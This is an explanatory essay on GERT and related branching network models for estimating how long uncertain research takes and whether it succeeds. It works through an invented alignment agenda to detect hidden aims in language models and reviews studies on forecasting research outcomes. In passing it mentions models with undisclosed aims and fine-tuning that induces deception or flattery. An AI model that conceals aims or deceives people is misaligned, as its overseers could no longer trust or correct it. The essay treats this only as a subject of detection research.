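# Branching network models for estimating how long uncertain research will take, and their use for AI alignment agendas

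## From milestone charts to networks with failures, retries and alternatives

A branching network model describes a project as a set of activities joined at points where the work may continue, fail, restart or switch to another approach. Each activity has a probability and a duration, which the model uses to calculate the project's chance of success and a distribution of possible finish dates. The best-known model of this kind, the Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique (GERT), dates from 1966 and came out of the Apollo programme. Planners have since used it for weapons, buildings and industrial equipment. It is also appealing for research, where work often fails or has to be repeated.

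An alignment research agenda is a research plan for making AI systems reliably act as intended. One agenda might try to infer a model's aims from its internal workings, and another might train two models to argue against each other so that a human judge can tell which is right. People who fund or lead such work need to estimate how long it will take, because a safety method is worth much less if it arrives after the systems that needed it. Money spent on an agenda that needs twenty years also cannot go to one that needs five. Funders and leaders must also ask whether the agenda will work at all, which a single completion date doesn't show.

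The simplest plan is a milestone chart, which lists steps in a fixed order with a duration for each. A team might plan to demonstrate a method on a small model by spring, repeat the result on a larger one by autumn, and spend the following year testing it against deliberate attempts to fool it. Adding up the durations gives a finishing date, assuming every step works the first time. Suppose there are four steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of working. All four work in only 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴), and the finishing date applies only to those. For the other 59 per cent, the chart gives no date and doesn't show what the researchers would do next.

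### PERT

The Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, improves on the chain by letting activities run in parallel and treating their durations as uncertain. The US Navy developed it in 1957–58, and it became famous through the Polaris missile project. A PERT plan is a network in which arrows stand for activities and circles stand for events. An event occurs once all the activities leading to it have finished.

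For each activity, the planner estimates an optimistic time *o*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *p*. PERT calculates the expected duration as (*o* + 4*m* + *p*) / 6, so estimates of 2, 4 and 12 months give an expected 5 months. As Sullivan and Hayya (1978) explain in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, the planner next finds the critical path, the route from start to finish with the longest total expected time, and treats its length as the expected length of the whole project. If the path contains enough activities, its total time should roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which the planner can use to estimate the chance of finishing by a given date.

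Estimates made this way are too short. Where two paths meet, the project has to wait for the slower one, and either might be slower. If two parallel activities each last one month or three, with equal chances, each averages two months, so PERT gives two months for the pair. But both finish within a month only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the pair takes three months, so the true average is two and a half. How much this matters in practice is disputed. Sullivan and Hayya report an analysis by MacCrimmon and Ryavec that found errors in the expected duration of up to 33 per cent in extreme cases and less than 5 or 10 per cent in realistic ones. They also cite an example from Hartley and Wortham with an optimistic bias of 172 per cent, presumably as a share of the PERT estimate, since an estimate can't be more than 100 per cent below the true duration.

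For anyone planning a research agenda, PERT's assumptions about the shape of a project are a more serious problem than an error of 5 or 10 per cent. Helgerson (1977), in *Graphical Evaluation and Review Technique (GERT)*, a study for the US Defense Systems Management College, lists them among the technique's limits: every activity must finish before the project can end, no event can occur twice, and the project can have only one outcome. His example is a programme manager whom a review board may send back to the drawing board, a step that no arrow in a PERT network can represent. A planner can stretch the pessimistic time to cover a repeated experiment, which may work well enough for small amounts of rework, but an experiment that may never succeed has no finite pessimistic time.

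### GERT

Pritsker's *GERT* (1966) removed these restrictions. The memorandum, which the RAND Corporation published in April 1966 under a NASA contract, grew out of a study of the terminal countdown of an Apollo space system. After each test in a countdown, the crew may carry on, begin a diagnosis, or run the test again. Others had already seen that PERT could not represent these alternatives. Eisner had suggested adding logical elements to PERT-type networks, and Elmaghraby had developed a notation and an algebra for what he called "generalized activity networks", though his algebra handled only constant durations. Pritsker allowed durations to vary at random. He also obtained exact results for one class of network by using methods from signal flowgraphs, the diagrams engineers use to represent systems of linear equations. One of the memorandum's fourteen worked examples concerns spending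 on research and development.

A GERT network consists of nodes and branches. A *node* is a point at which something has been reached or decided, such as "the prototype has passed its test". A *branch* is an activity leading from one node to another. It has a duration, fixed or random, and a probability, the chance that the project takes this branch once it has reached the node where the branch begins. A *loop* is a branch, or a series of branches, that returns to an earlier node, so that the team repeats the work. An *end state* (a "sink" in GERT manuals) is a node at which the project stops. A model of a research project needs at least two end states, one for success and one for abandonment.

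Every node has an input rule, which determines when the project reaches it, and an output rule, which determines what starts next. Pritsker defined three input rules and two output rules, giving six possible kinds of node.

| Rule | What it means | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| Input: exclusive-or | Any one incoming branch brings the project to the node, and only one can do so at a given time | A method is ready for trial, either straight from development or after a repair |
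| Input: inclusive-or | The incoming branch that finishes earliest brings the project to the node | Two teams look for a flaw in a proposed safety test, and the earlier discovery settles the matter |
| Input: and | All incoming branches must finish, and the slowest sets the time | A trial can begin once the trained model and the test questions both exist |
| Output: deterministic | All outgoing branches start | Once funding arrives, one team trains the model while another writes the test questions |
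| Output: probabilistic | Exactly one outgoing branch starts, by chance | After the trial, the method passes (probability 0.5), goes back for repair (0.3) or ends in abandonment (0.2) |

The choice between the two "or" rules depends on whether two incoming branches could both happen. If a team tries a second approach only after the first has failed, the node "some approach works" is exclusive-or. If two teams each try one approach at the same time, both may succeed, so the node is inclusive-or.

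PERT is the special case of GERT in which every node has the "and" input rule and the deterministic output rule. Every branch then has probability 1, and each activity happens exactly once. Runs of the same project can differ in how long the work takes but not in which work the team does. Since no activity can fail, there is no separate outcome for failure. Loops are also impossible, because the node a loop returned to would have to wait for all its incoming branches, including one that could not begin until the project had passed through that node. Helgerson adds that fixing every duration as well gives the Critical Path Method (CPM), a close relative of PERT from the same years.

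Loops must lead back to exclusive-or nodes, because only the earliest arrival counts at an inclusive-or node, and a returning branch always arrives later than the one that first brought the project there. In a simple loop, the repeated work must also start afresh with the same probabilities as before.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Pritsker's exact method works only for networks made up entirely of exclusive-or nodes, and analysts now usually run a GERT network as a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the project many times, draws random values for whatever is uncertain, and counts the results. According to Sullivan and Hayya, R. M. Van Slyke recommended this for PERT as early as 1963; his procedure drew a random duration for every activity and recorded the longest path each time. GERT also needs random draws to choose between branches. For the trial in the last row of the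 table, assuming that every repair leads back to another trial, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, the method passes and the run ends in success. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the method goes back for repair; the computer draws durations for the repair and another trial, adds them to the elapsed time, and draws another number to choose the next branch. Above 0.8, the run ends in abandonment. Of 10,000 such runs, about 7,100 would end in success, and a histogram of their finishing times would show how widely the dates spread. More runs give a closer approximation, and Barbosa, Ferreira and colleagues, in *On Simulating Nondeterministic Stochastic Activity Networks*, choose the number of runs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

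### Later versions and present use

The developers of GERT turned from algebra to simulation when they found that existing analytical tools could not reproduce some of the features they wanted. Their programs soon added to the six original node types. GERTS-IIIZ, the version Helgerson describes, can delay a node until two different activities out of three have finished, which would suit a claim that needs two successful replications. It can then cancel any activities still running.

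Several related methods followed. Q-GERT adds queues, so an activity may have to wait for a busy resource, which in AI research might be a shared computing cluster. VERT, the Venture Evaluation and Review Technique, tracks the performance of the result alongside time and cost. Elmaghraby's term "generalized activity networks" is still used for networks in which some activities may never happen, and Barbosa and colleagues add loops whose probability of repeating can change on each pass. Risk-event schedule simulation, which its proponents introduced in the early 2000s as "event chain methodology", starts with an ordinary schedule and adds events that may delay a task, trigger other events or restart finished work.

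None of these displaced PERT. In 1978, twenty years after PERT was introduced, Sullivan and Hayya found that it still dominated the textbooks, which gave Monte Carlo simulation a cursory treatment at best. They attributed this partly to the price of computing. Computing has since become cheap, and Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari (2025), in *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks*, call simulation the de facto standard for practical analysis of uncertainty. Yet their model, which uses neural networks to predict time and cost, still represents a project as a network without loops. *Critical Duration Index*, a paper on construction delays, notes that classical scheduling techniques are still widely used because they are simple, even though they are well known to underestimate the average duration. Random durations have therefore become common practice, but judging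 by this literature, branches and loops are still a minority interest.

So the cost of computing cannot be the whole explanation. A planner using GERT also has to supply a probability for every uncertain branch, as well as a duration. Helgerson, an enthusiast, reproduced a GERT network of a research effort in which solutions prove acceptable or unacceptable, and conceded that it would be "virtually impossible to support with accurate data". He still valued it as a means of communication, which is a fair reason to draw the network but does not support any number calculated from it.

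Some recent papers adopt the loops but not the rest of the approach. *Stochastic network–time PERT/CPM model with probabilistic rework (2025)* keeps an ordinary PERT network for software projects but adds gates, such as code review or security checks, after the activities. Each gate has a probability of failure, and each failure leads to a random amount of rework. Its simulations indicate that schedules which assume a single pass can understate the risk of finishing late, especially very late. *Planning and Scheduling Business Processes under Control-Flow Uncertainty (2026)* instead uses a tree with nodes for exclusive choices and for loops. The planner decides in advance which branches to provide for and how many repetitions to allow, and the model calculates the probability that events stay within the plan.

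GERT itself is still used, mostly in engineering. Ghaeli and Sadi-Nezhad (2017) reviewed the technique in *Recent advances on graphical evaluation and review techniques*. Nie, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a GERT network to calculate how much spare time a construction schedule should contain, and *Scheduling Model for Complex Equipment Development Considering Project Robustness* (2026) combines GERT with milestones and repeated tasks. Pregina and Kannan (2025) provide the most direct check against real projects in *A graphical evaluation and review technique for scheduling construction projects*. They scheduled 45 construction projects with GERT, compared the results with the actual durations and reported advantages over existing methods. This is encouraging for GERT as a scheduling tool but much weaker evidence for its use on research agendas, because builders have put up many similar structures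 and can estimate probabilities from past inspections and delays, whereas a team testing a new alignment method may have no comparable record.

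## Drawing the network for a research agenda

A planner draws the network before estimating any probabilities, and the drawing determines much of the forecast. If no branch leads to failure, the project can't fail in the model, whatever numbers the planner puts in later. Pritsker put the steps of GERT in this order, first turning a verbal description of the work into a network and then collecting data for the branches. Enlow and Pritsker worked through the first step for research in *Planning R & D Projects Using GERT* (1969), a report for NASA. They did not claim to have a general model, and expected other researchers to draw their own networks.

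### A research project in five milestones

Enlow and Pritsker begin with a clearly stated need and explicit criteria for judging proposals. The project then has to reach five milestones. The researchers agree on a definition of the problem, complete the research and propose solutions, evaluate the proposals for cost and time, complete a prototype (which may be a device, a set of equations or a computer simulation), and implement the solution. Each milestone has to be "objectively recognizable", so people can agree whether the project has reached it.

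Their main example is a manufacturer of microcircuits who needs extremely pure silicon crystals. The researchers break this need into three objectives: find a substitute that is already pure enough, purify the crystals after growing them, or grow them pure in the first place. For the second objective they consider zone refining, which redistributes a material's impurities by making it change phase, for example from liquid to solid. Manufacturers had already used it on germanium. The researchers have defined the problem once they have decided which phase changes to investigate.

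An engineer who takes on the change from solid to liquid starts with the literature. Enlow and Pritsker draw this as a loop, because after each source the engineer either consults another or moves on. A second loop covers tests of different configurations of the refining apparatus, and a third covers tests of how fast the molten zones should travel through the silicon. There are also longer loops. If the tests show the container is contaminating the silicon, the engineer needs a completely different configuration and has to go back to designing the apparatus, or even to the literature. Any solution must then meet a cost limit and a time limit. After three rejected proposals, the team abandons the research and re-examines the need.

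The complete network has no end state for failure, which is odd given that last rule. Enlow and Pritsker thought it unnecessary because the model already tracks time. They count a project as failed if the expected time to reach the final node, given that the project reaches it, exceeds the time allowed. This criterion classifies the whole plan as failed or not, but failure should be an outcome that occurs in some runs and not in others. Suppose a project consists of a single 12-month attempt with a one-in-ten chance of working, and is allowed 24 months. Its expected time given success is 12 months, so by their criterion it has not failed, although nine out of ten such projects would produce nothing.

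Taylor and Moore (1978), in *Project Management Using GERT Analysis*, drew a similar five-stage project with an explicit end state, "project washout", for cases where the search for a solution shows that none exists. In 1,000 simulated runs, 74.5 per cent ended in success after an average of 419 days, and 25.5 per cent in washout after an average of 182. The average over all runs, 358 days, is a poor estimate of either. The washout state lets a manager see how often the project fails, how soon, and how much has been spent by then (an average of $195,000, against $473,000 for a success). A funder choosing among several alignment agendas would want all of this, since researchers on an agenda that fails early can move to other work. Enlow and Pritsker did draw failure nodes in some of their smaller networks, so they did not object to them in principle.

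### From an agenda to a network

The following agenda and all its numbers are invented. A team wants a method for detecting whether a language model has an aim its developers don't know about. Approach A is to look for signs of such an aim in the model's internal activity. Approach B, the fallback, is to look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour across many staged situations.

The team should start at the far end of the network, with an observable test of success that is specific enough for two researchers looking at the same results to agree on whether it was met. "We can detect hidden aims" is too vague. In a better test, a separate group might train 40 models and give 20 of them a hidden aim, and the method would have to identify at least 16 of the 20 while wrongly flagging no more than 2 of the others. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. A more serious problem is that a method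 that finds planted aims may miss aims that arise by accident in training. The network can only forecast when the agenda will pass its test, so a weak test produces an early date for a result of little use.

The team can then find the steps by working backwards from the test. A trial on the largest available models requires a method that already works on small ones, and developing that method requires a precise account of what counts as a hidden aim. The three steps are therefore to formulate the problem, develop a method, and test it at scale. The five milestones of 1969 are a useful checklist here. A team that forgets to evaluate cost, for instance, may build a detector that works but needs more computing than any developer would pay for.

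In some industries, software can help draw the network. In *Data-driven project planning*, Cohen (2023) extracts a network from the records of similar past projects, such as aircraft maintenance jobs, in which many activities recur. The method uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark how far a process has got, because one Petri net can represent several versions of a project. An alignment team without such records has to draw the network from judgement, and will leave out anything the team hasn't thought of.

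For each step, the team lists mutually exclusive outcomes that together cover every case it can foresee. Taylor and Moore's stage for proposing a solution is a good example. The researchers may find a solution, discover that they have not done enough research, discover that they defined the problem wrongly, or conclude that no solution exists. Outcomes need separate branches only if they have different consequences for the project, as these four do.

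An attempt at approach A can end in three ways: it works on small models, it fails in a way the team knows how to repair, or it proves that A cannot work. Before the first attempt begins, the team should write down what would count as proof that A cannot work. For example, the signal A depends on might be absent even from models with a planted aim. Otherwise, researchers who have spent a year on an approach will be inclined to judge every failure repairable.

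The next step is to decide where each failure leads. Pritsker's example of a large programme has three possible responses to a failed project: repeat it, try a different approach, or abort the programme. The invented agenda uses all three. If A fails in a way that can be repaired, the team tries A again. If A can't be repaired, the team moves to B, and if B fails, the agenda ends. The decision to give up need not depend on a technical result. Enlow and Pritsker also proposed reviewing projects at regular intervals and cancelling the least promising when the budget could not cover them all. The drawing should include every condition for giving up, because the simulated team will keep working through fatigue or lack of money unless a branch stops it.

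In their conference talk *Four GERT Views of Planning R & D Projects*, Pritsker and Enlow recommend starting with a very simple network and breaking its branches into smaller ones until it is detailed enough for the planner's purpose and for collecting data. They also thought that collecting this data might be the biggest obstacle in research, which is a reason to stop adding detail early. Yet their 1969 report includes a network of about forty nodes for three researchers who discuss how to define a problem and then vote on it. Each researcher's probability of supporting a definition depends on who proposed it, and it is hard to see how a manager could estimate all these probabilities.

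A step is worth dividing if the team might give up or change course partway through, or if it has better evidence about the parts than about the whole. Suppose each attempt at A consists of recording a model's internal activity, training a detector on the recordings and checking the detector. If the team always does all three and learns nothing decisive until the check, one branch is enough. If poor recordings could lead the team to abandon the approach after two months, the recording should have its own branch. A rough first network can also show where more detail would be useful. Moore and Taylor's *Multiteam, Multiproject Research and Development Planning with GERT* (1977) used sensitivity analysis to find the stages at which changing the chances of success and failure might save the most time and money.

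### Chance and choice

GERT gives every branch a probability, whether the branch represents a result or a decision, so the two are easy to confuse. In the silicon example, the network assigns a probability to the engineer consulting another source, though the engineer actually decides whether to do so. Before GERT, Eisner's *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling* (1962) likewise handled alternative ways of carrying out research tasks by estimating the probability that the team would follow each one.

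Sipper (1970), in *A Dynamic Programming Approach to Planning with Decision Networks*, distinguishes choices from chance outcomes. He uses a "decision vertex", drawn as a triangle, where a manager picks one of several alternatives, and a "stochastic vertex", drawn as a small shaded triangle, where nobody controls the outcome. His example of a stochastic vertex is the weather on a building site. In practice, a branching point is a choice if someone on the project could settle it just by making a decision.

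Treating a choice as a chance event can distort a forecast. Suppose a team must choose between a quick approach with a 25 per cent chance of working and a slow one with a 50 per cent chance. A planner who draws the choice as a coin toss gets an overall chance of 37.5 per cent, which is wrong for both approaches. A funder who sees only that figure also can't tell that the slow approach is twice as likely to work.

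Sometimes it is reasonable to assign a probability to a choice. Sipper allows this when the planner doesn't yet know enough to choose but will by the time the project reaches that point, so the probability expresses present ignorance. An outside forecaster with no influence over the team is in much the same position. But if the choice will depend on a finding, it is clearer to assign the probability to the finding and state the choice as a rule. For example, "there is a 40 per cent chance that we switch to B" becomes "there is a 40 per cent chance that the recordings contain no usable signal, and in that case we switch to B". The team can check the second version against evidence, and can reconsider the rule without changing the probability.

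Pritsker wrote that his analysis could inform decisions but that the decision-making itself was "outside the scope of GERT". A planner therefore has to choose a policy first, write it next to the diagram, and draw a separate network for each serious alternative. This is only practical for a handful of policies. Sipper points out that fifteen decisions with two options each produce 32,768 combinations, and he turned to dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions without checking every sequence.

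The policy for the invented agenda is to try A first, repair it whenever possible, turn to B only if A fails beyond repair, and stop if B fails or if either method fails the test at scale. The 0.4 probability of repeating A in the table below is the chance of a repairable failure, since the policy is to repeat A after every such failure. A funder who thought it a mistake to stop after one failed test at scale could add a branch from that test back to A, but that would be a different agenda with a different forecast.

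### The example agenda

| Activity | Duration | Outcome | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulate the problem | 6 months | Problem formulated | 1 | First attempt at A |
| One attempt at approach A | 12 months | Works | 0.3 | Test at scale |
| | | Fails repairably | 0.4 | Another attempt at A |
| | | Proves A dead | 0.3 | Approach B |
| Approach B | 18 months | Works | 0.25 | Test at scale |
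| | | Fails | 0.75 | Abandonment |
| Test at scale | 6 months | Passes | 0.6 | Success |
| | | Fails | 0.4 | Abandonment |

The 12 months for another attempt include the repair. To keep the arithmetic simple, the durations are fixed, and the probabilities for A are the same on every attempt. Enlow and Pritsker doubted that loops of this kind suit researchers, who learn from their failures. The test at scale is equally hard whether the method comes from A or B.

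The planner can draw an attempt at A in two ways. The first is a single 12-month branch ending at a node, with three instantaneous branches leaving it, one for each outcome. The second is three 12-month branches from the start of the attempt, one for each outcome. The results are identical as long as every outcome takes the same time. If a dead end usually became obvious after six months, the second form would be more convenient because each branch can have its own duration.

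A and B never run at the same time, so only one branch at a time can lead to the test at scale, and every node in the network can have the exclusive-or input rule. In their own example, Enlow and Pritsker merged the separate checks on cost and time into one evaluation to achieve this, because networks with only exclusive-or inputs and probabilistic outputs are easier to analyse.

A milestone chain through A would give 24 months: 6 to formulate the problem, 12 for one attempt and 6 for the test. In the network, 24 months is the earliest the agenda can succeed. A single repair delays success to 36 months, and success through B takes at least 42. The agenda can also stay on schedule for 24 months and then be abandoned because the method fails the test at scale.

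### Common drawing errors

*Outcomes that overlap.* Pritsker redrew a network by Graham for a project to control a high-temperature system. The team was to investigate control by alternating current (AC) and by direct current (DC) at the same time, and each had a 0.6 chance of proving suitable. Treated as mutually exclusive outcomes, these would add up to 1.2, but Taylor and Moore note that the probabilities leaving a node must add up to 1. Rescaling them to 0.5 each would hide the error and remove the possibility that neither works. Pritsker instead used the four combinations: both suitable (0.36), only AC (0.24), only DC (0.24) and neither (0.16). He also replaced Graham's "suitable/unsuitable" nodes with separate nodes for specific events, because reaching a "suitable/unsuitable" node doesn't show which of the two happened.

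Overlap between branches is harder to spot when the team estimates all the probabilities together and makes them sum to 1. In the example agenda, a detector might meet the threshold on small models only after weeks of manual adjustment, which one researcher would call "works" and another "fails repairably". The planner can find such cases by describing a few imaginary results to several team members and asking each separately which branch the project would take.

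If a loop has no exit, the simulation never finishes, and the planner will notice. A loop whose only exit is success is more dangerous because the simulation runs normally. Suppose the team had left out the possibility that A is dead, and given each attempt a 0.3 chance of working and a 0.7 chance of needing repair. A would then work eventually in every run. The planner can check for this error by cutting the chance of success per attempt to 0.1 or 0.01. If the error is present, the dates get later but the chance of eventually getting through the loop stays at 100 per cent. Enlow and Pritsker's loops for searching the literature and testing the apparatus have success as their only exit, as does Taylor and Moore's prototype stage, where a faulty prototype can only lead to another prototype.

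A loop can also return to the wrong node. Taylor and Moore explain that their prototype loop does not go back to the node where the team has just finished looking for a solution because four branches leave that node, and a project that only needed to rebuild a prototype might end up redefining the problem or washing out. In the example agenda, a repair branch that led back to the start would add 18 months instead of 12, because the team would formulate the problem again each time. Narrating a few simulated runs aloud, step by step, usually exposes this kind of mistake.

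The final success node might be labelled "the method is reliable" or "the problem is solved", which is too vague for anyone to tell when it has been reached. The network still produces a date, so the error does not show in the output. It shows when the planner asks for the probability of the last branch and the team can't say what would count as taking it. The planner can also pick a published result from a neighbouring agenda and ask the team whether it would have counted as success. If members disagree, they have been estimating the dates of different events.

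## Estimating the chance and duration of each step

Estimates of each step's probability and duration can come from records of similar steps, small trials, or expert judgement. An alignment team will probably have to rely mostly on judgement. Records are still worth examining first, because fields that have them show how much can go wrong with estimates even when there is plenty of data.

### Records of similar steps

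Few kinds of research have records as good as those for new drugs. Every drug goes through roughly the same steps: small phase 1 trials that mostly test safety, phase 2 trials that test whether the drug seems to work, larger phase 3 trials to confirm this, and a regulator's decision. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) estimates success rates and durations from 406,038 entries of trial data on more than 21,000 compounds, covering 2000 to 2015, and breaks the rates down by disease, phase and type of sponsor, among other things.

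An industry analysis summarised in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* covered 9,985 transitions between phases of drug development. Only 30.7 per cent of drugs in phase 2 went on to phase 3, and the overall chance of approval was 9.6 per cent. The analysts calculated the overall chance by multiplying the success rates of the four steps, as a planner would along a path in a GERT network. For psychiatric drugs, the overall chance was only 6.2 per cent, so a psychiatric developer who used the general rate would overestimate the chance of approval by more than half. Choosing a comparison group is harder for an alignment team. It could compare a new detector of hidden aims with other detectors, with interpretability methods in general, or with all new machine-learning methods, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same success rate from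 each.

A recorded rate also depends on how its compilers defined success. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* counts a drug as passing phase 1 or 2 if a trial in the next phase has begun recruiting. It counts a drug as a commercial failure if the developer does nothing more with it for two years, so an effective drug can fail because a company lost interest. For phase 3, *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites one study with a success rate of 63 per cent and another in which 54 per cent of 640 trials failed. Lack of efficacy explained only 57 per cent of the failures in the second study. A team borrowing a failure rate from another field should check how many of the projects ran out of money or patients, especially if its network has a separate branch for losing funding.

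Some published success rates cover all the remaining steps, not just one. *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses a 10.8 per cent chance of authorisation for a therapy in phase 1, 16.0 per cent for one in phase 2 and 44.1 per cent for one in phase 3. A GERT network requires the chance of getting through each phase, which the planner can find by dividing each figure by the next. This gives 10.8/16.0, or about 68 per cent, for phase 1 and 16.0/44.1, or about 36 per cent, for phase 2. Using the three original figures as branch probabilities and multiplying them would put the chance of authorisation for a therapy in phase 1 at less than 1 per cent.

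Another error is to count unfinished projects as failures, which makes the estimated chance of success too low. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* reports a survey of 113 early trials of drug combinations. By the time of the survey, 15 combinations (13 per cent) had advanced beyond phase 2, but the estimate rose to 24.9 per cent after allowing for those still in progress. The estimate for regulatory approval was 12.4 per cent, with a wide 95 per cent interval, from 0 to 25.5 per cent, because only two combinations had been approved. Most alignment agendas are young, so the proportion that have already succeeded would also underestimate their chance of success. Leaving out the unfinished agendas would create a different bias if failures tend to finish sooner than successes.

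Even a good set of comparable studies leaves a lot of uncertainty about the next one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) includes a calculation for 47 pairs of an intervention and an outcome, each with at least three published papers. Predicting each study's result from the others on the same pair gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations, but a mean error of 0.170 because some predictions missed badly.

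### Small trials

If nobody has carried out a step before, the team may be able to try a small-scale version of it. For approach A in the example agenda, it could plant an aim in a few very small models and spend a couple of weeks looking for signs of it in their internal activity. This is often the best evidence available, but a handful of trials gives only a rough estimate of a probability. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 10 to 60 per cent. Even if each attempt had a 45 per cent chance of working, five out of five would fail about one time in twenty.

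The small version may also differ from the real step in ways that matter. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a dataset) would make it more prone to failures such as deception or flattery. One of their methods gave frontier models the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset. It predicted stronger models' behaviour less well than a statistical method that had no results from that dataset and relied mainly on an AI system's reading of the data. So a team shouldn't simply use its success rate on small models as the chance that the full-scale test will succeed.

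Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had two AI models each implement the same 66 ideas for improving a machine-learning program. For 58 of the ideas, the two results differed by no more than a quarter of the typical spread. The exceptions included vague ideas, which the two models interpreted differently, and a run that stopped before training had finished. If this holds for human teams too, a published failure is good evidence about an approach as long as the description is precise and the experiment ran to the end.

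### Asking experts

For everything else, the team has to ask people for estimates. An informal discussion tends to settle on the first number the most senior or most confident person mentions. Structured elicitation is meant to prevent this, and the Delphi method is perhaps its best-known version. A workable procedure for a research network has five steps.

1. *Define the event.* The question "Will approach A work?" invites everyone to answer a different question. A better one is: "If we make one attempt at A, will the method meet our threshold on small models within 12 months, without manual adjustment?" The list of outcomes should be the same as the list of branches in the network.

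2. *Ask each person separately.* Everyone writes down a probability for each outcome before any discussion, so that nobody can defer to anyone else. At least some of the experts should have no stake in the agenda, since the people who designed an approach are likely to be the most hopeful about it. For durations, it helps to ask for a low and a high value before a middle one. People who start with a middle value tend to stay too close to it.

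3. *Ask for reasons.* Each expert explains what would make the attempt succeed and what would make it fail, and the organiser circulates the answers without names. One expert may know of an unpublished attempt that the others have never heard of. Written reasons also expose bad arguments, for example that an approach must be promising because its mathematics is sophisticated.

4. *Let people revise alone.* After discussing the reasons, the experts give new estimates in private. This allows them to change their minds without having to admit it in front of colleagues, and to refuse to change them when everyone else has.

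5. *Combine the estimates.* The simplest method is to average them, outcome by outcome. Averages of probabilities that sum to 1 also sum to 1, whereas medians may not.

Suppose three experts consider the possible results of one attempt at A. The first gives 0.5 for "works", 0.4 for "fails repairably" and 0.1 for "proves A dead". The second gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the third gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the same as in the example agenda, but they hide that one expert thinks A is five times as likely to work as another does. The team should keep the individual answers, because if the first and third experts still disagree this much after reading each other's reasons, their disagreement shows more clearly than the average how little anyone knows.

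The team should also ask for separate estimates of how long an attempt will take if it succeeds and how long people will work on it before stopping if it fails. Failures may end early, as they did in Taylor and Moore's simulated project, or take longer than successes because people are reluctant to give up.

The example agenda allows 18 months for approach B whether it works or not. Suppose instead that B takes 18 months when it works, but the team usually gives up after 8 months when it doesn't. With a 25 per cent chance of success, the average attempt takes 10.5 months. A planner who used this average for both branches would place every success through B 7.5 months too early. An expert asked only "How long will B take?" might have the 18 months, the 8 months or the average in mind.

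### How well experts and AI systems predict research results

A careful procedure can remove some of the experts' mistakes but can't supply knowledge they lack. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could tell which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 pairs of ideas across five topics, including alignment. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority verdict was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), slightly worse than chance.

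The researchers agreed with their majority 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent expected from five people tossing coins, so there was little shared opinion for the vote to reveal. Choosing the best researcher for each topic after the fact raised the accuracy to 60 per cent, but this figure is biased upward because Wen and colleagues used the same pairs to select the researchers and to score them.

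This study is only limited evidence against asking experts. Forty-five pairs is a small sample, so the true accuracy of such panels could easily be 60 per cent, and Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as a challenging subset. The researchers were judging other people's ideas from summaries, while a team estimating its own next step knows much more about it and can take longer than nine minutes. Choosing between two ideas is also a different task from estimating the chance that one of them will pass a fixed test. Still, a planner who wants to use a figure such as 0.3 because experts supplied it needs to show that these experts can tell a 0.3 from a 0.5, since the study gives little reason to assume they can.

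A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up papers, did better. It got 64.4 per cent of the same 45 pairs right and 77 per cent of the full test set of 1,585. Without fine-tuning, the model was close to chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller model, which got 77.1 per cent right after training on past pairs, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training. That paper's pairs leave out near-ties, which makes the task easier. Both results suggest that past outcomes contain useful information about research and that people and models without this training make poor use of it.

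Bansal and colleagues had five frontier models predict how much each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the real results (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks, with the best model's R² at 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another. The 82 per cent may overstate how well the model would do in real research, because half of the changes came from requests for something that would lower the score. A research team proposes only changes it hopes will help, and needs to predict which of them won't help.

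The forecasts of Chen and colleagues are closer to alignment, and they are probabilities, the form a network uses. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Their best method scored 0.134 on 426 test cases. But the misbehaviour appeared in only about 22 per cent of those cases, so a forecaster who knew this and always said 22 per cent would have scored about 0.17. The method is a modest improvement on that.

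The same study shows that someone can know which of several steps is riskier without knowing how risky any of them is. The best method was a statistical one that combined four pieces of information, including an AI system's reading of the dataset and how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier runs. Chen and colleagues also gave the same information directly to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a probability. It ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical method did, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22 per cent. The statistical method had learned from past outcomes how to turn the information into probabilities, and it stopped improving after about 1,000 of them. Fine-tuning runs are short enough to produce that many outcomes, but research steps that take a year are not, and human experts who estimate such steps may well, like GPT-5.6 Sol, rank them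 reasonably well but give poor probabilities.

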